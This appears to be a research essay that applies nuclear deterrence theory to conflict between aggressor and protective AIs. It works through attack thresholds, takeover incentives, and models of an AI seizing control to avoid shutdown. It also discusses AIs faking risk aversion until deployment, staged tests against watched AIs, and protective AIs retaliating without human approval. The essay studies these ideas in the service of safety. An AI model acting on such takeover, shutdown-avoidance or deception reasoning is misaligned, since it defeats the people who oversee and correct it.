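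Saving 70% of the population from a given Soviet force would cost $28 billion. Kent's team allotted $12.8 billion of this to missile defense, $5.2 billion to civil defense, about $6 billion to missiles for attacking Soviet forces, and the rest to defenses against bombers and submarines. But the Soviets could respond by buying more missiles, so the key figure was how much the United States had to spend to offset each dollar of Soviet spending.

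That figure was first published as 80 cents for saving 70% of the population, which would have made protection slightly cheaper than attack. The team later realized it had priced Soviet missiles at the official exchange rate, which made them look too expensive. When it assumed they cost about as much as American missiles, it found that the United States would have to spend about $2 for each Soviet dollar to save 70%, and probably $6 to save 90%.

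McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race. He also saw that critics would describe 70% survival as 60 million dead. He instead proposed seeking a treaty to limit nationwide defenses, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1972. Kent remembers that limiting damage then disappeared from the list of official goals. His account seems a little oversimplified, since McNamara still judged additional weapons by how much damage they would limit in his December 1964 memorandum. But the government did largely give up trying to protect most of the population.

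Kent's ratio measures the cost of superiority and does not rule it out. At two to one, a country can stay protected if it is willing to spend twice as much as its rival. Nobody has measured such a ratio for conflict between AIs, but the same arithmetic applies. If an aggressor AI devoted a tenth of the world's compute to attack, protective AIs would need a fifth to offset it at two to one, and three-fifths at six to one. If defense took less compute than attack, they would need less than a tenth.

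### Did superiority win crises?

Political scientists have tried to measure the value of superiority by counting who wins crises. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, treated a crisis as a contest over who will run the greater risk of nuclear war. The side with more weapons would suffer less in such a war, so it should be willing to run more risk and win more often. Kroenig tested this on 26 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents, counting each pairing once from each side, for 52 observations. The pairings come from 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, four of them in South Asia, according to South Asian Voices, a publication on the region's security. The side with more warheads was more likely to win, even after Kroenig allowed for differences in conventional strength. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reported that superior states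 were "over ten times more likely" to achieve their basic goals.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, which appeared in the same journal issue as the other article (CNAS 2014). They studied more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behavior and threatened force if it refused. Many of these threats came from states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states did no better than others at getting their way, and having the larger arsenal did not help. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that few governments believe offensive nuclear threats because nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory and using them as punishment would seriously harm the user's own interests.

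The two studies define success differently. A state can win one of Kroenig's crises by keeping what it already has, while a compellent threat succeeds only if the other side gives something up. Ruiz and Preble (2026) center their case against superiority on the same distinction. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, they argue that advocates of superiority confuse deterrence with compellence and try to extract concessions with weapons that are good only for preventing catastrophe.

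The studies also draw on different cases. Kroenig took his from a database that tries to include every participant in a crisis, even minor ones. His American–Soviet crises include the 1964 intervention in the Congo, where the United States helped Belgian forces with a rescue mission but never confronted the Soviets directly. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected to including this case and to counting Britain and France separately from their American ally.

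Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran Kroenig's analysis in *Survivability not Superiority*, first correcting an error in the data. When one side wins a crisis, the other by definition doesn't, so the two observations in each pairing should be grouped together. A mislabeled variable had sorted the 52 observations into 17 groups instead of 26, which made the result look more certain than it was. Kroenig's original analysis implied a 0.3% chance of finding such a strong relationship if superiority made no difference. Correcting the groups raised this to 3.9%, and a better adjustment for the small sample raised it to 7.2%, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

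They then questioned how Kroenig had classified particular cases:

- France counted as a nuclear power in the 1961 Berlin crisis, although the data gave it an arsenal of zero.
- Israel counted as one in the Six-Day War of 1967, although the CIA told the White House beforehand that there were no nuclear weapons in the area.
- The 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union counted as a Soviet victory, although Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island.
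- India counted as superior to Pakistan in 1999 and 2001, although estimates of their arsenals overlapped.

To see how much these choices mattered, Higgins and colleagues ran the analysis many times, giving each of their corrections a set chance of being right. Even when that chance was only about 5%, the result no longer passed a looser 10% cutoff. This is only limited evidence against the result, which had started at 7.2%, already close to that cutoff. More seriously, they also found that in all but two of the cases, the Angolan and Afghan wars, the side with more nuclear weapons also had the stronger conventional forces. Separating the two effects statistically therefore relies mostly on guesses about situations that never occurred.

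An assured second strike did go with victory in nearly every version of the analysis. Higgins and colleagues warn against relying on this result because it comes from the same 26 pairings. It is also weak evidence for minimal deterrence, since most of the states that could count on retaliating in those decades had large and varied arsenals.

More data of this kind is unlikely to settle the dispute. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that studies have found nuclear weapons to have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on how crises end. It attributes the disagreement to crises following different logics, so a study's result depends on which crises researchers include and how they code them. If superiority decides some crises and is irrelevant to others, an average over twenty of them is of little use for predicting the next.

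For protective AIs, the distinction between deterrence and compellence may matter more than the statistics. Their main task is to deter attacks, so it would cost them little if superiority were useless for extracting concessions. Kroenig's finding would matter more if an aggressor AI took things in small steps, each too minor to justify full retaliation, and waited to see who backed down. (This is an inference from the nuclear debate. Neither study concerns AI.)

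### Is secure retaliation getting harder?

Robert Jervis's 1979 essay "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter" gives the best-known argument against superiority. Jervis argued that once each side can destroy the other's cities even after absorbing a first strike, extra weapons protect neither side, and the outcome of a crisis depends instead on how much each side cares about it.

For example, the United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea, but this advantage has not made it safe to overthrow the North Korean government or led that government to give up its weapons.

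The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press dispute Jervis's premise that retaliation will stay secure. They argue that accurate warheads can now destroy missiles in hardened silos and that better sensors can find hidden ones. Kent's figures show how much accuracy matters. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 silos, about 16 silos survive when each warhead has a 60% chance of success, and about one survives when the chance is 90%.

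Both positions could be right. Jervis argues that superiority is useless against an opponent with an assured ability to retaliate, and Lieber and Press argue that fewer opponents will have one. If they are all correct, a state would gain nothing from superiority until it was nearly able to disarm its rival, but would gain a great deal from any further advantage.

Lieber and Press's view has some historical support. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* describes a group of recent studies, including theirs, which find that nuclear states have constantly tried to undermine their rivals' ability to retaliate. Under Jervis's theory, these states had no reason to try. Lieber and Press write that "both superpowers were well aware of the benefits of nuclear primacy" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2023). But this is evidence of what governments believed, and governments can be wrong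 even when they spend heavily on a belief. Milne's account, in which each side kept hoping to escape mutual vulnerability and neither did, fits that possibility at least as well as it fits Lieber and Press's view.

The case of the United States and China was less clear. Milne calculated in 2017 that each could badly damage the other, but that the United States might be able to reduce its losses under some conditions. China's build-up since then is consistent with Chinese planners having done the same calculation.

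### Could advanced AI find or disable nuclear weapons?

Advanced AI could speed up the changes that Lieber and Press describe. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that it might undermine nuclear retaliation by revealing where submarines are, locating mobile missile launchers on land, or designing a missile defense that stops whatever survives a first strike. They also argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, would let a state speed up every later military invention, and that one that had it alone could end up dominating all the others. They don't estimate how likely any of these possibilities is.

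The political scientist James Fearon thinks a disarming strike is unlikely to succeed. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that such a strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right at almost the same time. The attacker has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, using sensors and missiles that can each fail. The attacker can never rehearse the whole operation, and even a brilliant AI would have no data from which to calculate the strike's chance of success. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, especially if the defender uses AI to produce decoys.

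The defender can also change its forces. Fearon suggests that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy ships and submarines can't follow. A state facing a near-perfect missile defense could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities ahead of time. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile defense could stop, apparently in part because it was concerned about American defenses.

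Fearon's argument is strongest where the attacker's problems are independent, so that solving one leaves the rest unsolved. Submarine detection might be an exception, because a single method could expose every submarine at once. The attacker would still have to sink them and deal with the defender's land-based forces. But the defender would need time to move its submarines or build something new, and Fearon says the speed of its response would depend on politics and organization. If an AI made such a discovery in secret, its owner might have a period when the old defenses no longer worked and new ones did not yet exist.

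Cyberattacks might disable weapons without destroying them. Fearon expects the effects to be temporary in most cases, so an attacker would have to follow up with bombs or an invasion before the defender recovered. He recommends cutting nuclear command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly, and sending orders with random codes printed on paper. The people who run those systems are harder to protect. If an AI could manipulate or blackmail them, or a country's leaders, Fearon is "not sure what could be done".

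## How large a loss must an aggressor AI face before an attack stops paying?

Better sensors, jammed radio links and blackmailed officers would all help an attacker by raising the chance that nobody retaliates. The higher that chance, the more damage retaliation must do when it does happen to deter the attack.

### The attack threshold

Suppose an aggressor AI has a chance p of removing all retaliation with its first strike. If it succeeds, it gains V compared with keeping the peace. If it fails, it ends up worse off by D. An AI that cares only about its average result will attack when

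pV > (1 − p)D.

To deter an attack, D has to be at least pV/(1 − p). *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), which studies how an alliance's voting rules affect deterrence, uses the same condition with different letters.

In the opening case, the aggressor held 10% of the world's compute and could seize another 5%, so V was 5%.

| Chance that the first strike removes all retaliation | Loss needed to deter | Loss needed in the opening case |
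|---|---|---|
| 50% | V | 5% of the world's compute |
| 67% | 2V | 10% |
| 90% | 9V | 45% |
| 99% | 99V | 495% |

The losses in the last two rows are impossible because the aggressor has only a tenth of the world's compute to lose. If compute is all it cares about, no retaliation can deter it once p rises above two-thirds. More weapons would help only if they lowered p. A bigger prize makes deterrence harder. If the same aggressor could seize all the rest of the world's compute, it would risk everything it owned for a chance of success slightly above 10%.

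D is a net loss. An aggressor that keeps captured data centers worth V and loses others worth 3V has a D of 2V. (This is why a threat to destroy three times the aggressor's gain failed earlier, when retaliation had a 25% chance of happening. The damage had to exceed four times the gain.)

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a version of the threshold for a nuclear standoff. It adds I, the cost of launching the attack, which the attacker pays whether or not the attack works. A first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

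(I + (1 − p)D)/p.

A loss the aggressor is sure to suffer deters much more than a threatened loss of the same size. At p = 0.9, if attacking is sure to lose the aggressor half the value of the prize, the D needed to deter it falls from 9V to 4V. Each unit of guaranteed loss replaces ten units of threatened damage, and at p = 0.99 it replaces a hundred. Protective AIs whose ability to retaliate probably won't survive an attack may therefore do better to spend their resources on ensuring that anyone who attacks their data centers suffers heavy losses in doing so.

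The same paper identifies a kind of loss that doesn't deter. In its model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, a misaligned system ruins both the developer that deployed it and the rival that waited. Each developer faces that ruin whether it deploys first or lets the other go first, so they race however terrible the ruin would be. Retaliation can fail to deter for the same reason. If protective AIs would shut down every misaligned AI they found, including peaceful ones, the threat of shutdown would give a misaligned AI no reason to stay peaceful.

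### What the aggressor expects if it waits

So far, waiting has meant peace. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a short RAND paper, pointed out that a government that waits might be attacked. He compared three outcomes for Soviet leaders: peace, striking first and being struck first. He then worked out how likely an American attack would have to seem before they preferred to strike. He called this the "critical risk":

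critical risk = (peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck).

Suppose Soviet leaders value peace at 100, striking first at 80 and being struck at 0. The critical risk is 20%, so they will attack if they think an American attack is any likelier than that. If the United States moves its weapons to submarines, a Soviet first strike brings much worse retaliation. If that lowers the value of striking first to 30, the critical risk rises to 70%. (The numbers are illustrative.)

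Ellsberg used this to criticize a plan to put unprotected missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, so they would hardly change the value to the Soviets of striking first. But they could do great damage if the United States fired them first. If they lower the value to the Soviets of being struck from 0 to −100, the critical risk falls from 20% to 10%, which makes a Soviet attack more likely. Ellsberg's paper doesn't discuss AI, but by the same reasoning, protective AIs that were good at disarming others and easy to destroy could give even a peaceful AI a reason to attack. This is a drawback of some routes to superiority.

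An AI under human control has a similar reason not to wait, since its operators might turn it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns one unit of reward for every time step it keeps running. Humans have a chance q of shutting it down in each step. It can instead pay a one-time cost to seize control and run forever. Seizing control pays if the cost is less than

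δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − q)),

where δ is how much the AI values a reward in the next step relative to the same reward now. With δ = 0.99 and q = 1%, the threshold is 48.75 units. The AI expects only 50.25 units from cooperating, so the takeover has to cost it almost as much as everything it would get under human control.

In Saklakov's model a takeover always succeeds, so its cost is certain, like I. The model is still useful for seeing what reassurance could do. If humans cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1% per step, the formula gives a threshold of only about 8 units. A believable promise not to turn off a peaceful AI could thus substitute for a much larger threat, but it would also weaken one of the main ways developers can correct an AI that has gone wrong.

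### How much damage would protect humanity's share?

An aggressor might prefer a bargain to a war and still offer people very little. Mohseni's model gives a figure for how much damage humans must be able to do to an AI that neither cares about them nor needs them if they are to stay as well off as before.

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

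where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI makes their resources more productive, and they can now reach the same payoff with a share of 1/s. If s is 10 they need a tenth of the resources, and if s is 100 they need a hundredth.

The AI's output is proportional to its own share. If it leaves humans a share x, it produces a fraction 1 − x of what it could produce with everything. If it fights and takes everything, the war costs it a fraction c of that output, leaving 1 − c. An AI that neither cares about humans nor depends on them will therefore accept a bargain only if x is less than c. Humans need x to be at least 1/s. An acceptable bargain that leaves them better off than before AI exists only if

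c > 1/s.

For an attack to be unprofitable, the AI must lose more than 10% of its potential output to war when s is 10, and more than 1% when s is 100. An AI that still depends on people would also lose their contribution, so the loss from war could be smaller. If it would lose 4% of its output without them, losing just over 6% to war is enough when s is 10.

In Mohseni's model, humans impose the loss. Applying the model to protective AIs is an inference, and it makes p matter again, because c is the loss the aggressor AI expects, not the loss it would suffer if retaliation came. If the aggressor thinks its first strike has a 90% chance of removing all retaliation, a threat to destroy all its output creates an expected loss of only 10%. When s is 10, that is just enough for the attack to break even. When people need less and s is 100, the protective AIs need to threaten just over a tenth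 of the aggressor's output.

A large enough c makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer people no more than they could get by fighting. If s is 10 and a war would leave humans with half their former payoff, that offer is a share of about 3.8%, well below the 10% they need. Protective AIs that could shield people from the war's effects would improve the offer without adding to the threat.

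### Sanctions and trade

Most conflicts with AIs might be over something smaller than all the world's resources. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. If the AI steals it, humans can impose sanctions, such as fines, limits on electricity and compute, or loss of internet access.

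The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. Sanctions deter theft if they would leave the AI worse off than trading, and if humans would lose less by imposing them than by tolerating the theft. If humans would lose more by imposing them, the AI steals and humans do nothing. Thompson thinks people might reasonably tolerate some of this theft, as societies tolerate some crime.

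In the game, theft is always punished, but adding a chance of escape connects the game to the attack threshold. Suppose unpunished theft is worth 10 to the AI, trade is worth 6 and punished theft is worth −2. Compared with trade, the AI gains 4 if it escapes punishment (V) and loses 8 if it doesn't (D), so it steals if its chance of escape is above two-thirds. If better terms raise the value of trade to 8, V falls to 2 and D rises to 10, and the AI steals only if its chance of escape is above 83%. Harsher punishment would have to lower the value of punished theft by 12, from −2 to −14, to have the same effect. Better terms need only a change of 2 in this example because they reduce V as well as raising D.

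Sanctions stop working when the AI is strong enough to undo or evade them. Imposing them would only add to humanity's losses, so in a single encounter the AI steals. Thompson argues that it might still hold back in order to protect its future income. People who lose everything have little reason to keep producing, and some could move to the territory of a rival AI. Suppose stealing brings in 100 this year and 10 in every later year, while a tax brings in 40 every year. The AI will choose the tax if it values next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's:

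(100 − 40)/(100 − 10) = 2/3.

Even an AI with only one chance to steal might not gain much, because people could produce just enough for themselves until the AI paid them in advance for more.

These restraints don't require protective AIs, but they do require an AI that wants what humans produce. Thompson expects the AI to leave some work to people because its own time would be better spent elsewhere. Mohseni agrees this could happen, but points out that people's work must be worth more to the AI than the share of resources they need. If their work is worth nothing to the AI, they can't deter it by refusing to work, and only the losses it would suffer in a conflict could restrain it.

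### What can an AI lose?

Losing most of its compute, the obvious target, might not hurt an aggressor AI much in the long run. If a copy survives with the means to rebuild, destroying 90% of the AI's data centers might only delay its plans by a few years, and a patient AI would mind that delay less than an impatient one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once an uncontrolled AI can copy itself and secure its own compute or energy.

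Retaliation can also fail to deter an AI that runs as many copies. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organization Forethought, distinguishes AIs whose running copies care about one another's resources from AIs whose copies care only about their own. Forethought uses the distinction to work out whom to pay, but it applies to retaliation too. Destroying a distant data center would not deter a copy that didn't care about the copies running there.

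It may be better to threaten the AI's future resources. A misaligned AI that wants to make paperclips can't do so openly, since its developers would modify it or shut it down. As Forethought points out, it therefore loses very little if a rebellion fails. Paying it for its work and letting it spend the money, subject to safety checks, would give it something to lose.

The survival of an AI's goals may matter to it more than its own survival. A paperclip maker could accept its own destruction if another AI would make the paperclips. Several AIs with the same goal might therefore send one of their number on an attack that it would not survive. Protective AIs would have to make the others pay for it, which means finding out who they were. (This is an inference. None of the models discussed here has several aggressors sharing a goal.)

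### Bounded goals and risk aversion

An AI with an insatiable goal can always use more resources, so V grows with the size of the prize. If an AI's goal is bounded and it already has nearly all it needs, V is close to zero. Mohseni finds that the same distinction matters for AIs that care somewhat about people. Once these AIs no longer need humans, greater capability pushes the required alignment toward perfection only if their goals are insatiable.

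The attack threshold rests on the assumption that the AI is risk-neutral, meaning that it values its tenth unit of resources as much as its first. Forethought shows that if such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it will cooperate only in return for more than half of it.

Forethought suggests training AIs to have diminishing use for resources, ideally with a utility function such as

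1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the value today of its future payments. The function never rises above 1, so the whole universe is worth little more to such an AI than a thousand dollars. Suppose it sees a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. An offer of about $394 is enough, or about ten cents a day.

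Under the same function, an AI with $1,000 already has 99.995% of the highest utility it can reach. If a failed attack would cost it all its money, it attacks only when its chance of success is above 99.995%, so a one in 20,000 chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. An AI with $100 would attack once its chance of success was above 63%. An AI ten thousand times less risk-averse would be as cautious with $10 million as the first AI is with $1,000.

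Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Forethought gives the example of an AI that would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It would never start a war, but it might commit many small, safe thefts. An AI that fears losing everything could also be easy for an aggressor to threaten, so protective AIs should probably not be very risk-averse.

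A bounded goal does not guarantee caution either. Suppose an AI wants only to solve one problem that needs nearly all the world's compute. If it has a tenth of that compute, it would risk losing it for almost any chance of success, because that tenth is worthless to it except as a means of getting the rest.

### How do current models respond?

Language models can learn to be more risk-averse, at least about hypothetical choices. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to act as if the description were always in their prompt. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and chooses between an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000. If it loses either gamble, it loses the whole $70,000. An AI with Forethought's utility function would choose the smaller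 but more likely prize.

The training made the models more risk-averse, though unevenly. On questions in a changed form, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models gave the target answer 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the original form. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. Risk aversion carried over strongly to gambles over computing time in the Gemma models, which is encouraging if an aggressor wants compute. It carried over more weakly to gambles over lives saved.

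All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. It is unclear whether this would make them safer. In Saklakov's model, a very short-sighted AI never seizes control, because it cares too little about the future that control would secure. But Thompson warns that short-sighted AIs would steal more. They would also care less about retaliation that came months later.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether a small Qwen model trained on low-stakes gambles stays cautious when the stakes are astronomical. Forethought describes the generalization as substantial but imperfect. Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they can't be sure it would stay cautious if it had one.

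Experiments with punishment have produced conflicting results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a game in which each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. When players could punish one another, final contributions rose by about twelve tokens in the original study with people but fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among language-model agents. In *Law in Silico* (2025), however, the crime rate among simulated citizens fell as the expected punishment became more severe, and reached zero once serious consequences were likely.

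The difference may lie in how clear the threat was. The simulated citizens read a plain statement of what would happen to offenders. In the token game, the agents who contributed most were punished more, so contributing did not protect them. This fits the point about shared losses, that punishment works only if good behavior avoids it. Neither experiment gave the models anything of their own to lose, so both are weak evidence about how an aggressor AI would behave.

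### Aggressors that no punishment deters

Some aggressors would attack however large the threat, because an AI that is almost certain it can prevent all retaliation has little reason to care what the retaliation would do. Forethought accepts that its proposal fails against AIs this confident, but expects weaker ones to come first and to have more doubts. They might suspect that an apparent chance to take over is a test, or that monitors are watching. Protective AIs could add to those doubts by staging false opportunities, which would reduce p without requiring more weapons.

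An AI that expects its developers to shut it down or retrain it anyway is also hard to deter, because a failed attack would leave it no worse off. This is probably the case developers could change most easily, by paying the AI or promising to keep it running. Neither offer would dissuade a risk-neutral AI with an insatiable goal and a fair chance of taking everything. Training might not make it cautious, because a capable AI could pretend to be risk-averse until its developers deployed it.

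*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests that a highly capable AI might ignore costs altogether, though this is less clear. Thompson replies in effect that avoiding unnecessary costs helps with almost any goal, so even an AI with strange aims should respond to incentives. That seems right for an AI that plans well and has a definite goal, but it doesn't cover one that malfunctions or misjudges its chances. Against an aggressor that is badly overconfident, or one that values nothing short of total control, a larger threat adds no deterrence, so the protective AIs have to make the attack fail.

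## Could a protective AI's means of retaliation survive a first attack?

An aggressor that does weigh consequences may hold back if the protective AIs could still retaliate after it attacked them. To retaliate, some of their chips, power and copies must survive, as some of Wohlstetter's bombers had to. Someone must decide to retaliate, the order must reach whatever will carry it out, and the retaliation must reach something the aggressor wants to keep. Nobody has measured how likely these steps are to succeed for AI systems, so estimates have to be based on how the systems run and on a few simple models.

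### Copies are easy to hide, but chips are not

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that its developer produces through training. A copy costs little more than the drive that holds it, unlike another squadron of bombers, so the model's owners could leave copies in a hundred buildings around the world. The news site Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers, so destroying one building would not destroy either of them.

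A copy of an AI on a drive can't do anything without chips and electricity, which are much harder to hide. A large data center never moves, and satellites can photograph it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares clusters of data centers to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. An enemy could also attack them through computer networks or suppliers, or stir up local anger at the power and water projects they depend on. Missile submarines are safer because they move and the sea conceals them. Sam Winter-Levy pointed out in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that anyone hunting them has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean.

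Protective AIs could keep many copies in storage and a few running on machines that the aggressor doesn't know about. The stored copies would be like India's stored warheads, hard to destroy but slow to use. The running copies might not need many chips. In the opening case, the protective AIs held a hundredth of the world's compute, or about 160,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of that, the remaining 16,000 could still run 320 copies, assuming each needed 50 chips (a guess, since models vary a great deal).

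Those copies could not train a better model quickly enough to help, but they could carry out a plan they had made before the attack. A force can therefore lose most of its compute and still retaliate, though it could not then outthink the aggressor throughout a long conflict.

### One flaw can disable every copy

Wohlstetter studied bombers that an attacker had to destroy one at a time, but a single flaw could disable every copy of a model, because the copies have the same weights and usually run on the same software. To show how much this matters, the example below uses invented percentages. It assumes that each hidden site has a 10% chance of escaping discovery, and that there is a 30% chance the attacker knows a flaw that disables every copy of a given design.

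| Protective force | Chance that at least one site survives |
|---|---|
| 100 sites, no shared flaw possible | over 99.9% |
| 100 sites, one design | 70% |
| 1,000 sites, one design | 70% |
| 50 sites of each of two designs, with unrelated flaws | 91% |

Adding a second design removes most of the risk that a first attack leaves no site able to retaliate, which another nine hundred copies of the first design would barely reduce. If any surviving site were certain to retaliate, the attack threshold implies that a second design would lower the loss needed to deter an attack from 43% of the aggressor's prize to about 10%.

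Real designs would not be fully independent, because developers train on similar data and buy chips from the same few companies. Developers would also have to make the second system loyal to humanity, and nobody yet knows how to be sure that even one system is loyal.

Hidden copies can also leak. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, writes that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and thinks this could keep it competitive. For protective AIs, theft would be a serious danger. If each of a hundred hidden copies had a 1% chance of theft per year, an aggressor would have a 63% chance of getting at least one within a year. It could then test attacks on the stolen copy in private until one worked. Fearon's best argument against a disarming nuclear strike was that nobody can rehearse it, and that argument is much weaker when the attacker has an exact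 copy of its target. (This is an inference. Fearon was writing about submarines and missiles.)

A more capable aggressor might also use a method that no defender has thought of. Planners can't sensibly estimate that risk, so the 30% in the example could be far too low. The history of cyberattacks is only mildly reassuring. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He attributes this to three characteristics that have confined most operations to tactical uses, but he expects AI to change all three, to differing degrees. The attackers in those operations were also no smarter than the defenders.

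### Who decides to retaliate?

RAND has run exercises on a similar situation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to work out what the attack meant for the country, discuss possible responses and recommend one.

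A real aggressor would have good reason to interfere with each of those steps. If protective AIs need human approval to retaliate, the aggressor can stop them by killing, deceiving or cutting off a fairly small group. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a site survives, an 80% chance that someone with authority is alive and sure who attacked, and an 80% chance that the order gets through. The chance of retaliation is then about 45%, and the loss needed to deter the aggressor rises from 43% of the prize to about 123%.

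Letting the protective AIs decide for themselves would remove two of those steps. Unlike human crews, identical copies that see the same evidence will tend to reach the same conclusion, so they could act together without exchanging a message. But false evidence would also fool all of them, and an aggressor might trick them into attacking someone innocent. A copy that has lost contact with its owners can't easily tell whether the cause is an attack or a broken cable.

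Hidden copies of a protective AI could spend days checking what had happened before doing anything irreversible. Burke valued submarines partly because their commanders could wait in the same way. But waiting would also give the aggressor time to search for the copies or secure whatever it had seized.

### Reaching an aggressor that has copies everywhere

Dispersal also protects aggressors. Vox suggests that if a hostile AI had copied itself onto servers around the world, people might have to shut down much of the internet to get rid of it.

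In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency measures against an AI that had spread in this way and threatened human survival: nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics on the ground, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI programs that would hunt the rogue one. He chose these measures because the United States could in principle take them alone and at short notice. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that preventing such a situation was therefore vital.

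A large part of the problem with these options is the harm they could do to people. Nuclear explosions in space could cripple power grids, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack and respond in kind. Nobody could be sure how much the explosions would damage the AI. An internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and probably be incomplete. The hunting programs would be more precise, but they remain speculative and might themselves escape control.

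Vermeer argues that the nuclear option makes sense only if it would weaken the AI's ability to threaten people more than people's ability to keep resisting. An AI with shielded machines or good backups might recover while people were still without power and communications. Protective AIs should probably apply the same test to any retaliation they plan. If they could threaten only damage on this scale, they would also be threatening the people they were meant to protect.

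But deterrence requires less than the task Vermeer studied. He looked for ways to stop or eradicate an AI that was already everywhere, whereas a deterrent only has to make the aggressor lose more than it would gain. He also set aside more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centers, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he thought these would likely be critical to an overall strategy. The aggressor in the opening case has a tenth of the world's compute in large data centers, so it has much more to lose in places that others can reach.

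### How much would destroying its data centers cost an aggressor?

A 2026 model of military strikes on American and Chinese compute gives some idea of the answer. It was built to study whether states could hold back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. The model starts with the effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) needed to train a superintelligent AI. It then projects when each country would reach that amount, using forecasts of chip production and software progress and data on chip locations. In the model, China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the strike. Destroying chips delays developers by leaving them fewer for training and fewer for the experiments that improve their software.

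| Strike | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50% to 90% of a country's compute once | Very little delay, since new chips soon make up the loss |
| Destroy the leading chip factories | Nearly ten times the delay at best, but much less if the strike comes late |
| Do both | A similar maximum delay, but later strikes remain useful |
| Do both, then destroy 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

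A strike in the last year of development did not delay superintelligence by more than three years in any version. The author's rough estimate for strikes in general is one to five years, and achieving that delay would require hitting several dozen sites. The attacked country could recover much of the lost time by giving nine-tenths of its surviving chips to its leading laboratory. This nearly canceled the effect of striking data centers and factories together, and after a strike on factories alone, it could leave the laboratory with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

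These results are discouraging for protective AIs that plan to retaliate against data centers. If an aggressor values each year's resources a little less than the previous year's, with an annual discount rate r, a three-year delay costs it

1 − (1 − r)³

of the value of its future. That is 3% at a discount rate of 1%, and 27% at a rate of 10%. In Mohseni's model, with resources ten times as productive as before AI, the aggressor has to expect to lose more than a tenth. A three-year delay would achieve that only if its discount rate was above about 3.5%, and only if the retaliation was certain.

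The delay would hurt the aggressor more if it had rivals that kept growing. If their compute tripled every year, an aggressor that stood still for three years would fall behind them by a factor of 27. Destroying some of an aggressor's data centers could then make it lose its place among the leading AIs, and it may value that place far more than the chips.

An aggressor AI would also find it harder than a government to recover. A government can order companies to hand over their chips, and the model assumes that it keeps paying for new data centers while an enemy is bombing them. An AI that had just attacked people would have to steal its chips or persuade someone to sell them. The model's author concluded that a strike's effect depends less on how much compute it destroys than on whether the victim can replace it. Protective AIs could therefore do a great deal of damage just by getting chipmakers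 and power companies to stop supplying the aggressor. This stops working if the aggressor runs its own factories and power stations, which is a reason for people to keep control of them. (The model covers only states, so applying it to an aggressor AI is an inference.)

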